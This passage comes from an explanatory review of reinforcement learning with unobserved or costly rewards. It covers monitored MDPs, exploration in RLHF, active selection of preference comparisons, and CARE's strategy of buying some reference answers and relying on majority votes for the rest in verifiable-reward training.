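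The maze is designed to favour caution, since the invisible cells really are worth −10. The older method can also learn to avoid them if its estimates start at −10. Kazemipour and colleagues tested that version, and it still learned more slowly, especially when the monitor had many states and actions to try.

They also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. With optimism alone, the agent visited the invisible cells endlessly. With pessimism but no observe episodes, it succeeded when the button always worked, because one attempt was enough to show whether a reward was visible, but it gave up too early when the button worked 5% of the time. At that rate, an agent needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a particular reward once.

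Optimism alone did as well as the full method when every reward in the maze could be seen, which seems to conflict with the corridor example. This is probably because the optimistic agent gives the same high starting value to any action whose reward it has never seen, whether or not it would see the reward this time, so looking has no disadvantage at first. The button also starts in the "on" position in half of all episodes, so the agent can see some rewards without having to turn it on.

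### Guessing from similar states

An agent doesn't have to assume the worst about a reward it can't see if it has seen the rewards of similar states. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, study a robot that waters eight plants in a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one, but it doesn't always see these rewards. A neural network trained on the visible rewards can predict that a dry plant needs water even if nobody monitors it, whereas a table that stores each reward separately has no information about that plant.

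With such a network, the robot performed nearly as well as possible in some environments where an agent using a table could never determine whether its policy was right. Treating unseen rewards as zero, or leaving those steps out of training, could lead to worse policies.

The network can also generalise too far. A robot that has seen rewards only for watering ordinary plants might overwater a cactus. Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward networks and choose actions using the average of the lowest predictions. Suppose four networks predict 1, 0.8, 0.5 and −1 for watering an unfamiliar plant. A robot using the overall average, 0.325, would water it, but a cautious robot using the average of the two lowest, −0.25, would leave it alone. This caution makes little difference when the networks give similar predictions, which is an advantage over giving every invisible reward the lowest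 possible value.

This helps the robot use the rewards it has seen, but not find more. The robot still explores by taking random actions, which become rarer over time. In tests by Parisi and colleagues, exploring that way often failed when the agent had to accept a penalty or make a detour to see a reward.

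## Language models trained on rated answers: known dynamics and costly rewards

A language model that writes a single answer to a prompt has no dynamics to learn, unlike the agent in the corridor. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, like most work on the subject, therefore treats the transitions as deterministic. If the text so far is "The parcel is at the" and the model picks "gate", the next state is "The parcel is at the gate", with probability 1.

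We can also treat the whole answer as one action. *CPGD* (2025) points out that the episode then ends after one step and the problem has no transition probabilities. It becomes a bandit like the medical trial, where the prompt replaces the patient's medical history, each possible answer is an arm, and only the ratings are unknown.

But there are far more arms than in the trial. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the training program has to predict most ratings from those of similar answers. A bad answer also does less harm than a bad treatment, because no user sees what the model writes during training. Generating an answer without having it rated takes only computing time.

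The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers with a high predicted reward. Some of the reward function can stay unknown here too, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all comparisons unchanged (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*). The prompt is like an unavoidable action, since every answer to it starts from the same text.

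The dynamics become unknown again when someone or something else adds to the text. In a conversation, the next state includes the user's reply. For a model that uses tools, it may include a search result or an error message. If a tool always gives the same output for the same input, the model has to try each input only once, but a user may answer the same question differently each time.

### Which answers to write and which to rate

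The training program has to decide which answers the model should write and which of them a rater should see. Research on exploration in RLHF often deals only with the first decision. A well-known example is XPO, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, built on a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model. It uses

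β × ln(probability of the answer now / its probability under the original model)

as an estimate of the answer's reward, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, and adjusts the model until these estimates fit the raters' choices. A large β keeps the model close to the original. In each round, XPO does the following:

1. The current model writes one answer to a prompt and the original model writes another.
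2. A rater picks the better one.
3. The program refits the current model to all the choices so far, with an extra term that lowers the probability of the original model's answers.

The extra term makes the method optimistic by shifting probability towards answers that the original model rarely wrote and that the data have not yet ruled out. If raters dislike these answers, later comparisons lower their probability.

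Xie and colleagues show why the extra term can be necessary, using a problem with only two possible answers in which the original model almost never writes the better one. Without the term, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially in 1/β. At β = 0.01, the model may still be 0.125 short of the best value after 134,000 comparisons.

XPO buys a rating for every pair it generates, so its guarantee doesn't contradict the failure of optimism when rewards have a price.

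The evidence for XPO is limited. In a small test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it scored 29.4 on one chat benchmark and 27.2 on another, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the extra term. Xie and colleagues warn that separate training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points. Their guarantee covers unknown transitions only if the transitions are deterministic, so it doesn't extend to conversations with unpredictable users. Their bound on the shortfall also grows exponentially with the highest total reward, and raising that reward from 1 to 5 makes the bound at least 3,000 times as large. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) criticises this kind of exponential growth in optimistic methods and proposes a different way of sampling answers, whose bound is polynomial in all the model's parameters.

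### A threshold for buying a comparison

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) made the second decision separately. Their theoretical method assumes that rewards are linear in d known features and that the best answer's reward exceeds every other answer's by at least Δ. It picks one answer at random and a second optimistically, then computes how uncertain the outcome of comparing them is. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the method uses the answers without asking for a rating. Otherwise it replaces the optimistic answer with one drawn from its current policy and asks for a comparison.

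Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most d²/Δ and the number of comparisons at most d²/Δ², however many prompts arrive. Ji and colleagues report these as two separate measures and point out that Tucker and colleagues instead include the price in the reward. If we add a price of c per comparison, the total is

d² × (Δ + c) / Δ²,

which resembles the bound of Schur and colleagues for two treatments. With Δ = 0.1 and c = 0.5, comparisons make up five sixths of this total. But the threshold depends on neither c nor the number of prompts still to come, so the method would follow the same rule at any price.

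For a real language model, Ji and colleagues used a simpler rule. They took Zephyr-7B and a dataset of 62,000 pairs of answers that already had labels. When the model's reward estimates for two answers were close, the program looked up the label. When they were far apart, it used the model's own prediction as the label. (The printed formula has the inequality the other way round, but the explanation and the results fit this version.)

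The selective method averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks with 32,000 labels, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO with all 62,000. But ordinary DPO had already reached 58.6 after about 36,000 labels, without choosing them, which makes the saving less impressive. Results also varied widely between tasks. The selective method gained 3.6 points on a test of truthfulness and lost 1.2 on school mathematics. With only 16,000 labels, its mathematics score fell to 20.4, from 27.9 before training.

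### Is a near tie worth a label?

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also favours pairs with nearly equal rewards, because they are the most ambiguous, so a label is informative. In the medical trial, a near tie was a reason to stop buying results, since choosing the wrong treatment would make little difference. The cases differ because comparing two answers can also improve predictions for thousands of other prompts, whereas the trial's results informed only one choice.

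Labeling a near tie can still be a waste if people disagree about which answer is better. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how far each pair is from the reward model's training data. Their program sends unfamiliar pairs to a language model that reasons before judging, and leaves the rest to the reward model, which uses less compute.

The expensive judge is worth calling only where it is more accurate. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, a leading reward model chose the better answer 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so 78.9% of the time. Sending the judge unfamiliar pairs of answers worked better than sending it the same number of random pairs, both for predicting preferences and for training a language model.

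*RLTHF* (2025) similarly divides the labeling between a language model and people. The language model labels everything first, and people then correct the cases that seem hardest. According to the paper, this was about as accurate as having people label the whole dataset, with 6–7% of the human annotations.

### Ten times fewer comparisons

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched a standard procedure that used 200,000 comparisons of answers. They needed fewer than 20,000 because they chose which answers to compare. For each prompt, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters writes 16 answers. Several reward predictors estimate how good the answers are, and the method uses the uncertainty in these estimates to choose two answers for a rater to compare. It updates the reward predictors and the language model after every 64 prompts.

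The standard procedure collects all its comparisons on answers from the starting model, then fits the reward model and trains the language model. This resembles exploring first and asking for ratings afterwards, but exploring first reveals little when the dynamics are already known. Early ratings help the model write better answers, and comparing those answers is more useful than comparing more from the starting model.

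The test doesn't show how much of the tenfold saving comes from this, because the new method also adds a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevents a collapse that Asghari and colleagues saw in earlier methods of this kind. No people took part; a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters and also judged the final answers. The paper's figure of a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons is an extrapolation.

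The program still buys one comparison for every prompt. It chooses the pair well, but it never considers whether to skip the rating.

### When a program can check the answer

A program can grade a model's answers to many mathematics and programming problems, so nobody has to read them. It compares the model's final result with a reference answer, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

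Reference answers save money mainly because each one can be used to rate any number of attempts. Suppose a training set has 17,000 problems, an expert charges £5 to solve each one, and the model makes eight attempts at every problem in each of two passes. The reference answers cost £85,000 and provide 272,000 ratings, at about 31p each. If the expert instead charged £5 to read each attempt, the ratings would cost £1.36 million. Often the reference answers already exist, and each rating then requires only the computing time to check an attempt.

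Legal advice or a treatment plan usually has no single correct answer to compare it with. Two good answers may have little in common, so an expert has to read each new one. A reward model can use earlier judgements to rate new answers, but it may be wrong about unfamiliar ones, and training can lead the language model to write more of those.

Automatic checking still leaves the cost of writing reference answers. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) points out that they can be prohibitively expensive in fields such as medicine and finance, where writing them takes expertise. One way to avoid this cost is to have the model attempt a problem several times and treat its most common answer as correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that this works at first and then fails. Training on wrong majority answers makes them more common, which makes the next majority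 vote less accurate.

Their own method, CARE, buys some reference answers and uses the majority vote for others. It looks for problems where a wrong vote would distort training most. Suppose three attempts out of four give 12 and one gives 15. Training uses each attempt's reward minus the average of the four, divided by their standard deviation:

| Answer treated as correct | Signal for each "12" | Signal for the "15" |
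|---|---|---|
| 12 (majority vote) | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 20 (no attempt is right) | 0 | 0 |

If the correct answer is 15, the majority vote pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, and the distance between the two sets of signals is 4. If it is 20, the distance is 2. Buying the reference answer would stop the harm in both cases, but only the first case includes a correct attempt for the model to learn from.

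CARE can't compute this distance before it has the reference answer, so two small networks predict it from the attempts. One estimates whether the majority is right, and CARE keeps the votes rated most reliable. The other estimates the distance for the remaining problems. CARE buys reference answers where the predicted distance is largest and leaves the rest out of training.

Wang and colleagues tested CARE on Qwen3 models of three sizes, buying reference answers for 20% of the training samples. The table shows average percentage scores on six mathematics benchmarks. In the "random" column, the program used majority votes for the other 80%.

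| Parameters | Before training | Majority votes only | 20% random | 20% chosen by CARE | All reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| 4 billion | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 8 billion | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Random labels hardly helped, because the remaining wrong votes still misled the model. When Wang and colleagues used the true distances to choose the 20% but kept every other majority vote, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.0, lower than its score with CARE. So leaving doubtful problems out of training seems to matter too.

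*Smart Picks in the Dark* describes a method that counts how often the model switches from one line of reasoning to another. The method obtains reference answers for the problems with the most switches, uses majority votes for those in the middle and discards the easiest. With 29.3% of the problems labelled, the trained model did slightly better than one trained on all the reference answers. Random selection would have wasted many labels, since the model already answered over 67% of randomly chosen problems consistently and correctly.

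### A budget instead of a price

None of these experiments subtracts a query cost from the training objective, and no published language-model experiment seems to do so. Wang and colleagues limit the share of labels, Ji and colleagues set an uncertainty threshold, and Asghari and colleagues count the comparisons needed to reach a given performance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, likewise describes the problem as choosing comparisons under a limited annotation budget.

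A fixed labelling budget can buy too many or too few labels. Suppose that going from 20% to 100% of the reference answers in the CARE test means buying another 13,600 at £5 each, or £68,000. This would add 4.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, at about £17,000 per point, but only 1.0 point for the 8-billion-parameter model. If these are the only two options, a company that values each point at £30,000 should choose full labelling for the 4-billion-parameter model and stop at 20% for the 8-billion-parameter one. It might do better by stopping between the two, since a 1.7-billion-parameter model matched full labelling with 40% of the labels.
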